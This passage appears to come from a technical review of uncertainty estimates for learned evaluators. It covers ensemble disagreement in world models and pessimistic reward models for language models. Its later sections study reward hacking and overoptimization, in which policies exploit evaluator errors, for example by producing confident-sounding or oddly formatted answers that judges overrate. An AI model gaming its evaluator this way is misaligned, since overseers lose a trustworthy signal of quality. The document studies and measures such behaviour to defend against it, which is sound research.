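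When L is 1 or more, they prove that no method can guarantee both coverage and a useful bound in every environment. For example, an operator might publish a forecast of the probability that the next customer will buy a product. In one world, the true probability is always 0.001 above the forecast, and in another it is always 0.001 below. With repeated retraining, the forecast drifts up to 99.9% in the first world and down to 0.1% in the second. A 95% bound must therefore include "buys" in the first world and "doesn't buy" in the second. However much data the operator has, the gap between the two worlds could be too small to tell which one is real, so the bound has to include both outcomes.

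This is a worst case over all environments, and a particular market with L above 1 may be easier to predict. But an operator cannot estimate L or γ from records made under a single policy, because those records show only how people responded to that policy. The operator has to vary the policy and observe how people respond, or know enough about the people affected to put a bound on their reactions.

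## Whether ensemble disagreement measures a world model's error

Calibration needs recorded outcomes, and an operator may have none for a new policy. An evaluator can compute ensemble disagreement for any action it can feed into the world model, without any outcomes beyond those used in training. MOReL and some later versions of MOPO use this disagreement in place of the guaranteed limit on model error that their proofs require. This works only if the disagreement is large wherever the model is wrong.

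### How a deep ensemble works

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained separately on the same task. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend using five. Each network starts from different random parameters and trains on the same data in a different random order. The trained networks tend to agree on cases like those in the data and to differ on unfamiliar ones, where the data don't determine the answer.

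Each network m gives a forecast μₘ and an estimate σₘ of how far the outcome is likely to stray from it. For an outcome y, training penalizes the network by

ln σ + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

If the forecast is off by 4, the penalty is 8 with σ = 1, about 1.9 with σ = 4, and about 2.4 with σ = 10. The penalty is lowest when σ matches the size of the error, so a network does worse if its σ is too small or too large.

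The ensemble's forecast is μ, the average of the members' forecasts. Its uncertainty has two parts:

total variance = average of σₘ² + average of (μₘ − μ)²

The second part is the disagreement, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the usual uncertainty estimate for an ensemble of world models. The square root of the disagreement, the spread, is in the same units as the forecast.

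Disagreement alone can greatly underestimate a model's error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested it on a benchmark in which networks predict a song's release year. Intervals computed from the disagreement of five networks should have contained 80% of the true years but contained only 20%. Ensembles that also learned a standard deviation σ were well calibrated.

### Errors that the members share

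The members' average squared error splits exactly into two terms:

average of (μₘ − y)² = (μ − y)² + average of (μₘ − μ)²

The last term is again the disagreement, which the evaluator can compute without knowing y. The term before it is the squared error of the average forecast. It includes any error the members share, and the evaluator can't compute it until it knows y.

Suppose five networks predict that the delivery robot will use 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 percentage points of charge on an errand, but it uses 14. Their disagreement, measured as the variance of the predictions, is 0.02, while the squared error of the average prediction is 4² = 16. The standard deviation of the predictions is about 0.14, so the average is off by about 28 standard deviations.

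This could happen if all the recorded errands took place in summer and the networks' inputs don't include a thermometer reading. On a cold day the networks receive the same inputs as in summer and give the same answer. Learning σ doesn't help, because σ reflects only the errors in the summer data. If σ is 1, the total uncertainty is about 1.01, and under a normal curve an error of 4 or more should occur about once in 13,000 errands, but it might occur on every cold day.

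Adding more networks doesn't reduce a shared error either. If the members' errors were independent and averaged zero, the expected squared error of the average forecast would be inversely proportional to the number of members. But an error of 4 shared by all members would remain 4 whether the ensemble had five networks or five thousand.

An ensemble's members can also agree on unfamiliar inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then showed it letters. The members generally disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit, and they agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

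### Ranking errors and stating their size

An evaluator might use ensemble disagreement to find the forecasts most likely to be wrong, or to state how wrong a forecast could be. Suppose three forecasts are off by 1, 2 and 6. If the ensemble's predictions have spreads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the spreads rank the errors correctly but are ten times too small. If every spread is 3, the average size is right, but the evaluator can't tell which forecast is worst.

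A rule such as "send the most uncertain tenth of plans to a human" only requires ensemble disagreement to rank plans by their error, but a lower bound requires it to reflect the size of the error. If an ensemble forecasts 5 with a spread of 0.6 and the outcome is −1, subtracting the spread gives a lower bound of 4.4, and an evaluator with a threshold of 0 would approve the action.

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) measured both abilities in a world model for a four-legged robot. The model came from *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), which trains a walking policy inside it with a version of MOPO that penalizes ensemble disagreement. The paper reports that the disagreement "closely follows the trend of the prediction error", but it shows this in a plot and gives no number for it.

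Singh ran the published model on ten recorded episodes of 20 seconds each, which gave 20 separate test stretches. He compared the order of the spreads with the order of the errors using rank correlation, which is +1 when the two orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was +0.90 over forecasts of up to 100 steps, or two seconds.

Errors usually grow the further ahead a model forecasts, so counting the steps would also rank them fairly well. Disagreement ranked errors better than the step count did at every forecast length from 8 steps up. When Singh compared it with another free signal, the size of the change the model predicts, disagreement also did better on 70 shorter stretches, but one of his tests on the full stretches was inconclusive.

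The ensemble's spread was far too small relative to its errors. Over 100-step forecasts, only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one spread of the forecast, a measure Singh calls one-sigma coverage. It would be about 68% if errors followed a normal curve and the spread were the right size.

### Why the spread was too small

Part of the shortfall appeared after a single step, when the model starts from the robot's true state and no earlier errors have built up. Coverage at that step was 16%, and Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 to reach 68%. He points out that a model can be wrong because of chance, because the data don't determine its parameters, or because no setting of its parameters fits the world. Ensemble disagreement reflects at most the uncertainty about the parameters.

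Each of the five members also shared 89% of its parameters with the others. The shared parameters formed one large network, the trunk, which turned the robot's recent history into a list of numbers. Each member had its own small network, or head, which took that list as input. If the trunk left out a fact about the robot's footing, none of the heads could use it or disagree about it.

When Singh trained fully separate networks on the same robot's data, the ratio of error to spread over 100 steps fell by a factor of about 1.8. Separate networks also have more parameters in total, so their independence may not explain the whole improvement. Their squared errors were about 2.6 times what the spread implied even one step ahead, though that figure comes from only four test stretches.

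Longer forecasts made things worse because, after each step, the program averaged the five members' forecasts and gave every member that average as its next starting point, which erased the differences between them.

For example, suppose the members predict that a robot drifts sideways by −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 cm per step, while the true drift is 0.3 cm:

| | After 1 step | After 100 steps, averaged inputs | After 100 steps, own predictions |
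|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the average forecast | 0.3 cm | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Spread | 0.14 cm | 0.14 cm | 14 cm |
| Error divided by spread | 2.1 | 212 | 2.1 |

If the members' average prediction is fed back to all of them as the next input, the spread at step 100 measures only their disagreement about that step. When each member instead receives its own predictions as input, the spread grows along with the error, but it still doesn't capture drift that none of them predicts.

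Singh tried this on the published model, and one-sigma coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, still less than half of the nominal 68%.

He doesn't count the whole gap against the original method. MOPO's penalty is meant to cover the error of one step at a time, so it doesn't need a spread that accumulates. A constant shortfall may not matter either, because the multiplier λ in the penalty can make up for it. But the spread doesn't show how large λ should be, so someone still has to work that out.

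The members' own estimates σ couldn't fill the gap, because they had shrunk almost to nothing. The program didn't use the training penalty given above. It drew a random value from each forecast's distribution and penalized the squared error of that value, which on average equals

(μ − y)² + σ²

This is lowest at σ = 0, however noisy the world is. After one step, the published model's σ was 1,827 times smaller than its error. Li and colleagues had taken the low values as a sign that the robot's movements involve little randomness. Singh checked his explanation on artificial data with known noise, where the program's penalty gave a σ about 22 times too small and the standard penalty gave nearly the right one. (The published method reports σ but doesn't use it in the reward.)

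### What rescaling repaired

If a spread ranks errors well, multiplying it by a suitable number might turn it into a usable bound. The multiplier needed here for 68% coverage rose from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368, so Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each forecast length. He set the multipliers on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth, repeating this so that each episode was the test episode once.

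One-sigma coverage of the published model then came within ten points of 68% at every length. But the two-sigma interval, which should contain about 95% of outcomes, contained only 84% at 100 steps. Very large errors were more common than under a normal distribution. Those errors matter most when an evaluator is meant to guard against disasters, and intervals scaled by a multiplier fitted to typical errors missed many of them.

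Fitting a multiplier directly to the largest errors would be better but takes more data. Only whole episodes count as exchangeable cases, so nine episodes can support a finite conformal bound with at most 90% coverage.

It is also unclear how well the repair carries over to new data. Nobody recorded which episodes the published model had trained on, so it may have seen all ten. Singh therefore trained his own versions and tested each on episodes it had never seen. Averaged over all of them, coverage at 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly right. But only 72 of the 180 combinations of multiplier, test stretch and forecast length had coverage acceptably close to the target. Coverage was too high on some stretches and too low on others, and these errors offset each other in the average.

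All of these results come from one robot with one gait and one small dataset, so the exact multipliers probably don't apply to other models. But the effects of a shared trunk and of averaged inputs follow from how the program works, so other ensembles built the same way are likely to have similar problems. Singh didn't train a policy, so he didn't test whether the undersized spread leads to worse walking.

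### Imagined paths that return to familiar ground

The robot model uses directly measured quantities such as joint angles and speeds. Many other world models compress each camera image into a latent state (a short list of numbers) and forecast how that state will change. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a different failure in these models, which can make the ranking wrong as well as the scale.

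They studied two versions of the world model behind Dreamer, which trains policies on imagined experience. The four simulated tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. They trained five models per task from different random starts, along with an ensemble of five networks to measure disagreement about the next latent state.

For each trained model, they chose ten starting points where the ensemble disagreed least and ten where it disagreed most. They had the model predict 50 steps from each, then replayed the same actions in the simulator to see where the body actually went.

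The error grew as the imagined path got longer, whether the starting point was familiar or unfamiliar, but disagreement didn't grow with it. Disagreement stayed low throughout when the starting point was familiar. When it was unfamiliar, disagreement began high, as it should, but soon fell to the same low level while the imagined body kept moving away from the real one.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to the imagined paths drifting back towards regions of the latent space that the training data cover well. Suppose a walking robot stumbles in a way the data hardly cover. The model may predict that it recovers its stride, because nearly every sequence in the data shows a robot in stride, while the real robot falls over. Once the imagined robot is striding again, all five networks agree because they correctly predict what follows from that state, even though the real robot is no longer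 in it.

The models also overestimated rewards along imagined paths. In these tasks, the familiar regions seem to be where the trained policy does well, so a path that drifts back to them collects rewards the real body never earns. An evaluator that penalizes disagreement would then subtract almost nothing from an inflated reward.

When the model received a new camera image at every step, its predictions from familiar starting points stayed accurate. The errors therefore came mostly from predicting many steps without new images, not from the network that translated latent states into body positions.

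For comparison, Berger and colleagues looked at an ensemble that forecasts directly measured states of a similar running cheetah. From an unfamiliar start, its predicted path became unstable, and disagreement rose along with the error. This fits Singh's high rank correlation, which also came from measured states. However, the comparison uses only a few example paths from one model. The evidence for the drift comes from two-dimensional pictures of the latent space, and Berger and colleagues describe the drift as an observation rather than a definitive finding. Their finding that disagreement fell while error grew is better established, since they measured it over hundreds of paths in each task.

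They suspect that the cause lies in how these models learn their latent states. If so, a better ensemble wouldn't fix it.

### The defence of a correct ranking

Defenders of ensembles can accept most of these criticisms and still find disagreement useful. Li and colleagues trained policies with several values of the multiplier λ. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards inside the model by exploiting its errors, then collided or failed to walk when tested outside it. With λ at 2 or above, they were too cautious to learn much, and a value in between worked best.

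The penalty clearly steered the policies, even though the spread was much too small as a measure of error. But the designers couldn't have chosen λ, the weight on the spread, from the order of the spreads alone. Suppose one plan has a forecast reward of 10 and a spread of 2, and another has a reward of 8 and a spread of 1. With λ = 1 the plans score 8 and 7, so the first ranks higher. With λ = 3 they score 4 and 5, so the second does. The designers found the right λ by testing policies outside the model, including some that collided. Such testing may be acceptable for a robot in a laboratory but not for a medical treatment.

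A plan can also be unsafe even when its forecast error is low. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot crossing an area with fixed and moving obstacles. The robot collided in 26% of runs with no penalty and in 34% with a strong penalty for disagreement. The rise may partly be chance, as there were only 200 runs per setting, but the penalty didn't prevent collisions. Penalizing plans that brought the robot close to an obstacle cut the rate to 1%. Disagreement was only weakly related to collisions, because the models in an ensemble can all predict that the robot will hit a wall. This small experiment isn't evidence against using disagreement as a sign of forecast error, but it means an evaluator also has to score the predicted outcome.

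A correct ranking may be most useful as a conformal score. As with the battery margins for flat and hilly routes, calibration sets a limit q on the ratio of error to spread, and a new case with spread u gets a margin of q × u. A good ranking narrows the margins where the model is accurate, and the coverage guarantee still holds if the ranking is poor, though the bound can be wider.

Calibration corrects an overall error of scale, including the average effect of mistakes the ensemble members share. It can't show which cases have large shared mistakes, because the error in each case can't be measured until the outcome arrives.

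### When the policy changes

Unlike a fixed margin, this kind of bound can keep its coverage when a new policy makes errors larger, provided the ratio of error to spread keeps the same distribution. Suppose errors under the old policy were about 1 with a spread of 0.1, and the new policy raises them to 5. If the spread rises to 0.5, a limit of q = 10 on the ratio gives a margin of 5, which is wide enough. If the spread stays at 0.1, the margin is still 1 and the bound fails.

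In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lu, Ball and colleagues tested whether ensemble disagreement still tracks a world model's error when a policy exploits the model. They trained policies inside world models without any penalty, selected the five whose rewards the model overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the real simulator. For a simulated cheetah, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.61, compared with 0.82 on records from other policies that hadn't trained in the model. For a one-legged hopper, it was 0.79 in both cases.

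The ranking remained useful even where policies had exploited the model, which is fairly good news for ensembles. Lu and colleagues also found that the spread could be low far from the training data where the model was accurate, so it doesn't simply measure novelty. But the ordinary correlation, which depends on size as well as order, was only 0.52 for the cheetah and 0.55 for the hopper.

In an image-based world model, ensemble disagreement no longer ranked errors when the actions were random. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared the disagreement among five predictors with their errors on a simulated cheetah. The rank correlation was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when they were random.

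Vakalis tried to correct this by combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. The combination ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone in the models it was designed on. When applied unchanged to two other kinds of world model, it did slightly worse than disagreement alone, which still ranked their errors usefully. An operator therefore can't assume that a ranking tested on one model or one policy will hold for another.

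Weighting or recalibration can set a new limit q if the data include enough cases, with outcomes, like those the new policy will meet. If the data include none, there is nothing to weight, and low disagreement doesn't show that the old limit still applies. In the battery example, a spread of 0.14 and q = 10 give a margin of 1.4, so the evaluator would conclude that the errand uses at most 11.4 points of charge. If the robot has 12 points to spare, the evaluator approves the errand, but the errand needs 14 and the robot runs short. One cold errand, or an engineer who knows how batteries behave in winter, could reveal the mistake, but more summer errands wouldn't.

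## Whether a pessimistic evaluator holds up when language models are trained against it

Developers routinely train language models to score highly with a learned evaluator, so experiments on these models can show how optimization affects an imperfect score and whether a more pessimistic score holds up better. The results apply to outcome bounds only by analogy, because these evaluators rate a response without forecasting what would happen if someone acted on it, and their ratings aren't bounds with a stated probability.

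### Reward models and overoptimization

The usual evaluator is a reward model, a language model that learns from pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. It gives each response a score r. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that people prefer the first response:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Only the difference matters, so a reward model could add 10 points to the score of every response to a prompt and fit the data equally well. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that this makes the lowest score in an ensemble meaningless, since each member may have a different zero point. They add a small training penalty that keeps each pair's scores centred near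 zero.

Developers commonly optimize against a reward model in two ways. Best-of-n selection samples n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. To limit how far the policy drifts, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the starting one. For best-of-n selection, this divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 2.5 for 32 responses and 5.2 for 512.

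Overoptimization occurs when optimizing a policy to score higher on an imperfect evaluator starts to lower its true quality. Measuring this decline requires a better evaluator. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes how Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. The three researchers optimized responses against a smaller reward model and scored the results with the large one. The gold score rose at first, then fell as optimization continued.

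Gold evaluators also make mistakes, so experiments on problems with checkable answers are more trustworthy. The strongest gold evaluator that Eisenstein and colleagues used agreed with the human choice on 79.5% of held-out pairs of summaries and 71.5% of pairs of chat replies. Afrin and Shihab compared two reference judges from different model families and found that the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to disagree about which responses were better.

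### The 2023 studies of ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues compared averaging the scores of several reward models with two more cautious rules, one that used the lowest score and one that took disagreement among the models into account. According to Afrin and Shihab, the cautious rules could substantially reduce overoptimization, particularly when some of the training labels were wrong. The labels were synthetic, so it is unclear how well the rules would work with real human preferences.

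Eisenstein and colleagues used three tasks. Two of them, summarizing online posts and replying in a chat, used human preferences. The third was writing summaries that stay true to a news article. They also varied how much the ensemble's members differed. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" combined five reward models with different pretraining seeds, while a "finetune ensemble" combined five that shared a pretraining seed.

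On held-out data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. For the largest size, accuracy on pairs of summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The differences appeared under optimization. When one model picked the best of n responses, models with other pretraining seeds rated its picks much lower than it did, while the ratings from models with the same seed were closer to its own. Two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Larger models still disagreed, and reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

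Ensembles were more robust than single reward models, and pretrain ensembles did better than finetune ensembles. But policies still exploited errors that all ensemble members shared. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chat assistants overused formulaic answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues also tried several ways of combining the scores, including the average minus the standard deviation. They found that taking the lowest score, the most pessimistic rule, did worse overall than the others.

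### How quickly extra judges stop helping

Afrin and Shihab work out how much protection an ensemble can give when its members' errors overlap. Suppose there are J judges whose errors each have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The error of their average score then has the variance

v = σ² × ( 1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J )

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, averaging five of them reduces the variance from σ² to 0.6σ², but no number of judges can reduce it below 0.5σ². The five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. In one of the paper's audits, four real judges from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

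The main theorem concerns best-of-K selection. It assumes that the error of the average score has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Leaving aside any offset common to all the candidates, the winner's score then overstates its quality by, on average,

at most √(2v × ln K)

The winner may also be worse than the best of the K candidates, by at most twice this amount on average. Errors in the scores of both the winner and the best candidate contribute to this loss, as they do for the greedy learner in a bandit.

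Here is the limit on the overstatement when σ is 1 and the correlation is 0.5:

| Judges | 32 candidates | 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Going from 32 to 1,024 candidates cancels the benefit of unlimited extra judges. Still, squaring the number of candidates raises the limit by only 41%.

The theorem also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, as long as the same limit on the errors holds whatever the search has already found. A search that learns can easily break this condition. If training rewards a policy for confident-sounding answers because judges overrate them, the policy will produce more of them, and the errors in their scores will mostly be positive. Afrin and Shihab state that the result doesn't cover training in which the condition fails as the policy changes. The guarantee therefore applies to picking from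 a list, and it may not apply to the reinforcement learning that developers use.

Even picking from a list requires knowing v. Afrin and Shihab tried to bound it using 80 pairs of responses on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The estimated variance was typically about 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so every bound was as wide as the scale permitted. A useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs.

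They also used GSM8K to compare rules for combining judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each rule picked one. On 120 test problems, a perfect evaluator would have found a correct answer 36.7% of the time. The average score of five judges picked a correct answer 10.0% of the time, and the best single judge 7.5%. The two pessimistic rules, taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement, each reached 10.8%. That is one more problem out of 120 than the plain average, so pessimism had no detectable advantage over it. Using five judges instead of one improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, averaged over all the single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

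The small model solved only about 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, so any rule had few correct answers to select. In a separate audit with 32 candidates, going from one judge to four cut the overstatement of the winner's score by 33% for one language model and 46% for another. The quality lost by not picking the best candidate fell by only 10% and 16%. These figures are a rough guide because only one group of judges of each kind took part. An ensemble may make its winner's score much more accurate without making the winner much better. The more accurate score is still useful to an evaluator that has to approve or veto.

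### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

An alternative is to penalize responses unlike those the reward model can judge well. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, borrow a technique from reinforcement learning, where programs often seek out situations they can't yet predict. They turn it around and avoid such responses:

1. Take a trained reward model and freeze it.
2. Train a second, smaller network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses.
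3. For a new response, measure how far the second network's prediction is from the real features. Call this error α.
4. Pick the response with the highest value of r − λ × α, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

This has the same form as the penalized reward in MOPO, but it needs only one reward model. The second network predicts typical responses well because it has trained on similar ones, so a large error suggests that a response is unusual.

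In the main experiment, a language model with 3 billion parameters answered problems from GSM8K and two harder sets, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. The second network trained only on responses to GSM8K problems. The table shows the highest accuracy for any n up to 512 before each arrow and the accuracy at 512 after it, both in percent.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
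| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The first column clearly shows overoptimization, which the penalty reduced on all three sets but did not eliminate. In Yu and colleagues' own figures, accuracy on GSM8K drops 1.5 points from its peak, although they write that it keeps improving with n.

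In one of their examples, a problem about laundry, Raymond does half as much as Sarah, but one response took half of David's amount and presented the wrong answer in a long, orderly explanation. The reward model ranked this response first out of 1,000 without the penalty and 996th with it. The response also lacked the required answer format, which typical responses include, so the penalty may have caught the odd format and not the faulty reasoning. That works when faulty reasoning comes with an odd format, but a wrong answer in an ordinary format would probably escape the penalty.

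The results for the harder problems support pessimism less than they appear to, because on both sets the best method ignored the reward model and picked the most typical response. This resembles choosing the most common arm in a bandit's records, which can beat pessimism when the usual behaviour is good. The right strength for the penalty therefore depends on how bad the reward model is on the new task, and measuring this requires correct answers for that task.

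How well the penalty works also depends on the design of the second network. A larger network reproduced the features more accurately but gave a final accuracy on GSM8K of only 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for smaller ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger network also learned to predict unusual responses. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network gave a final accuracy of at most 74.9%.

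### What the theory of caution assumes

Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting, where each response is a list of numerical features drawn from a normal distribution. True quality is a weighted sum of some of these features. The reward model weights those features correctly, but it also gives weight to irrelevant ones, such as length.

Let g be the standard deviation of the genuine part of the score and h that of the irrelevant part. Best-of-N selection by the reward model then achieves this share of the highest possible expected quality:

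1 / √(1 + (h/g)²)

The share is 71% if the two parts vary equally and 32% if the irrelevant part varies three times as much. With a strong enough penalty on the irrelevant features, the expected loss stays below a fixed limit for any number of responses N. The best available quality grows like √(2 ln N), so the share lost to pessimism shrinks towards zero.

This supports penalizing the right features, but the simplified world lacks the problem the penalty is meant to solve. The reward model's share doesn't depend on N, so the quality of its pick keeps rising as N grows. In the experiments, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew. Explaining the fall would require something this world leaves out, such as errors that get worse for extreme responses.

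The theory also assumes that the second network trains on examples without any irrelevant features, so that these features stand out later. In the experiments, it trained on the language model's own responses, which presumably included some of the irrelevant features that the reward model scores highly. Yu and colleagues describe the setting as a simplified abstraction, and the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

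### Training the evaluator on its own favourites

Best-of-n selection finds responses that a reward model overrates. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, use those same responses to correct the reward model. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps. It first samples a batch of responses and lets the current reward model pick the best of each batch. It then adjusts the reward model to lower the following sum:

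(average score of its picks − average score of reference responses) + β × (error on human preferences)

Reducing the first part lowers the scores that the reward model gives to the responses it rates highest. The second part keeps it from marking down responses that people prefer. Together, they lower scores mainly where the human comparisons leave room for doubt. Suppose a reward model gives long summaries 2 extra points, and the comparisons say little about length. PET can remove those points with almost no increase in the error on human preferences. If people clearly prefer long summaries, removing the points would raise that error, so most of them stay.

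Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts with models of about 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. They then used reinforcement learning to train policies against the ordinary and the pessimistic reward models, with and without the KL penalty:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries | KL divergence from the start |
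|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model made the policy far worse than the starting policy, which had won 25.6% of comparisons. Training against the pessimistic reward model, also without the penalty, produced a policy that did well even though it had moved far from the starting policy. This is the most direct evidence that a learned evaluator can be pessimistic enough to hold up when a policy is trained against it.

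The reward model stayed pessimistic under this optimization, which was far stronger than the search it was trained against. The optimization reached a KL divergence of 114, which best-of-n selection could match only with an n of at least about 10⁵⁰. During PET, the reward model was trained only against responses selected as the best of 64, a divergence of at most 3.2.

Training against the pessimistic reward model gave a result only 0.6 percentage points better than training against the ordinary one with a KL penalty, too little to count as an improvement. Pessimism mostly did the same job as the KL penalty in a different way, and combining the two lowered the result by several points. The advantage was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the true score was available. The pessimistic method reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for ordinary reinforcement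 learning with a KL penalty and 95.0% for the best other method.

The theorem behind PET doesn't cover the result without the KL penalty. It concerns best-of-n selection, and says that the pessimistic reward model does nearly as well as any other in its class whose picks the data support. It also assumes that the true reward is one of the functions the model can represent. With N human comparisons and scores between −R and R, the limit on the loss is

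(1 + e^R)² × (C² + 1) × √(6 × D) / (4√N)

where C measures how poorly the data support the rival policy, and D grows with the variety of reward functions under consideration. Take scores between −3 and 3, a C of 1 and a D of only 10. Limiting the loss to 1 point would then take about 3 million comparisons. A language model can represent an enormous variety of functions, so its D would be much larger. The evidence for PET is thus almost entirely experimental, and it comes from small models and, for summaries, from an artificial judge.

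### A conservative policy with an ordinary evaluator

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution can backfire. They first trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on recorded preferences using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the preferences without a separate reward model. A setting called β determines how strongly DPO keeps the policy close to its starting point. They used three values of β, then trained each resulting policy further by reinforcement learning against the average score of three reward models. The questions came from GSM8K, so they could check the policies' answers against the correct ones.

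To measure damage, they divide the reward models' current score and the current accuracy by their respective starting values. They then subtract the accuracy ratio from the score ratio and add up the differences over the whole run, counting only the positive ones. The totals were 31.1 for the lowest β, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest. The most conservative policy seemingly suffered nearly five times as much damage as the least conservative one.

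There are reasons to doubt this. With only three values of β, the damage would come out in increasing order one time in six by chance. Sahoo and colleagues give no error bars and acknowledge that a broader study is needed.

The measure itself may also have produced the pattern. For the lowest β, the gap at times fell to about −3 million, which suggests that the starting accuracy was zero or close to it. The formula adds about 0.0000001 to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, so if the first batch contained no correct answers, a later accuracy of 36% would become a ratio of about 3 million. The gap would then be a very large negative number whenever the policy got anything right, and the total, which ignores negative values, would record little damage. If the other policies started with a few correct answers, their totals would be on a very different scale.

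The proposed explanation is also weak. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes a policy's responses less varied, which leads it into regions where the reward models are unreliable. But the variety of word choices, measured by entropy, was almost the same for all three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in the appendix shows variety rising with β, the opposite of the claim in the main text. The most conservative policy's responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, but that doesn't show what caused the damage.

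β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the later training, so changing it changed two things at once. The result is a reason to check what happens when a conservative policy keeps learning, but it's too weak to support the recommendation that developers avoid high values of β.

### Where the results conflict

*Pessimism's Paradox* tests something different from the work on PET and caution, so the two don't conflict, though they appear to. Sahoo and colleagues made the starting policy conservative and then optimized the plain average of the reward models' scores, which didn't penalize responses on which the models disagreed. Even if the finding is right, it shows that a conservative starting policy can't make up for an evaluator that isn't pessimistic, which is not evidence against using a pessimistic one.

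The disagreement about ensembles is harder to resolve. Coste and colleagues found that cautious rules helped, while Afrin and Shihab found no advantage over the average. One possible reason is that 32 candidates are too few for overoptimization to do much harm. But with only 16 responses, Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward model won 38.2% of comparisons, compared with 28.4% for the ordinary one. Having few candidates therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from pessimism, although the tasks were different.

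The source of the pessimism probably matters more. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, only uses differences among the judges, and a panel equivalent to 1.5 independent judges has few useful differences. PET uses responses that the reward model overrated, and the caution penalty uses how unfamiliar a response is, so both can lower a score that every judge in a panel would have agreed on. This would also explain why different pretraining seeds helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, since they made the judges' errors more independent. Nobody has compared all these methods on the same task with the same amount of search, so this remains a conjecture.

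Search strength matters more when deciding how far to trust a success. Caution was tested only by choosing from lists of up to 512 responses, which diverges from ordinary behaviour by at most 5.2. A reinforcement learner can diverge more than 20 times as far and can learn to produce responses that look familiar. PET did hold up under such training, but Xu and colleagues report only the final policy's quality, so we can't tell whether quality had levelled off or had already begun to fall.

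None of these studies measures how often a lower bound still holds once a policy is trained against it, which is the most important measurement for outcome bounds. As with MOPO's penalty, better choices don't show that the score is a valid lower bound. Human preferences fix only the differences between scores, so a reward model also has no natural threshold for "safe enough". A proper test of the analogy would calibrate a lower bound on the chance that an answer is correct, train a policy against that bound, and count how often it holds at each stage of training.
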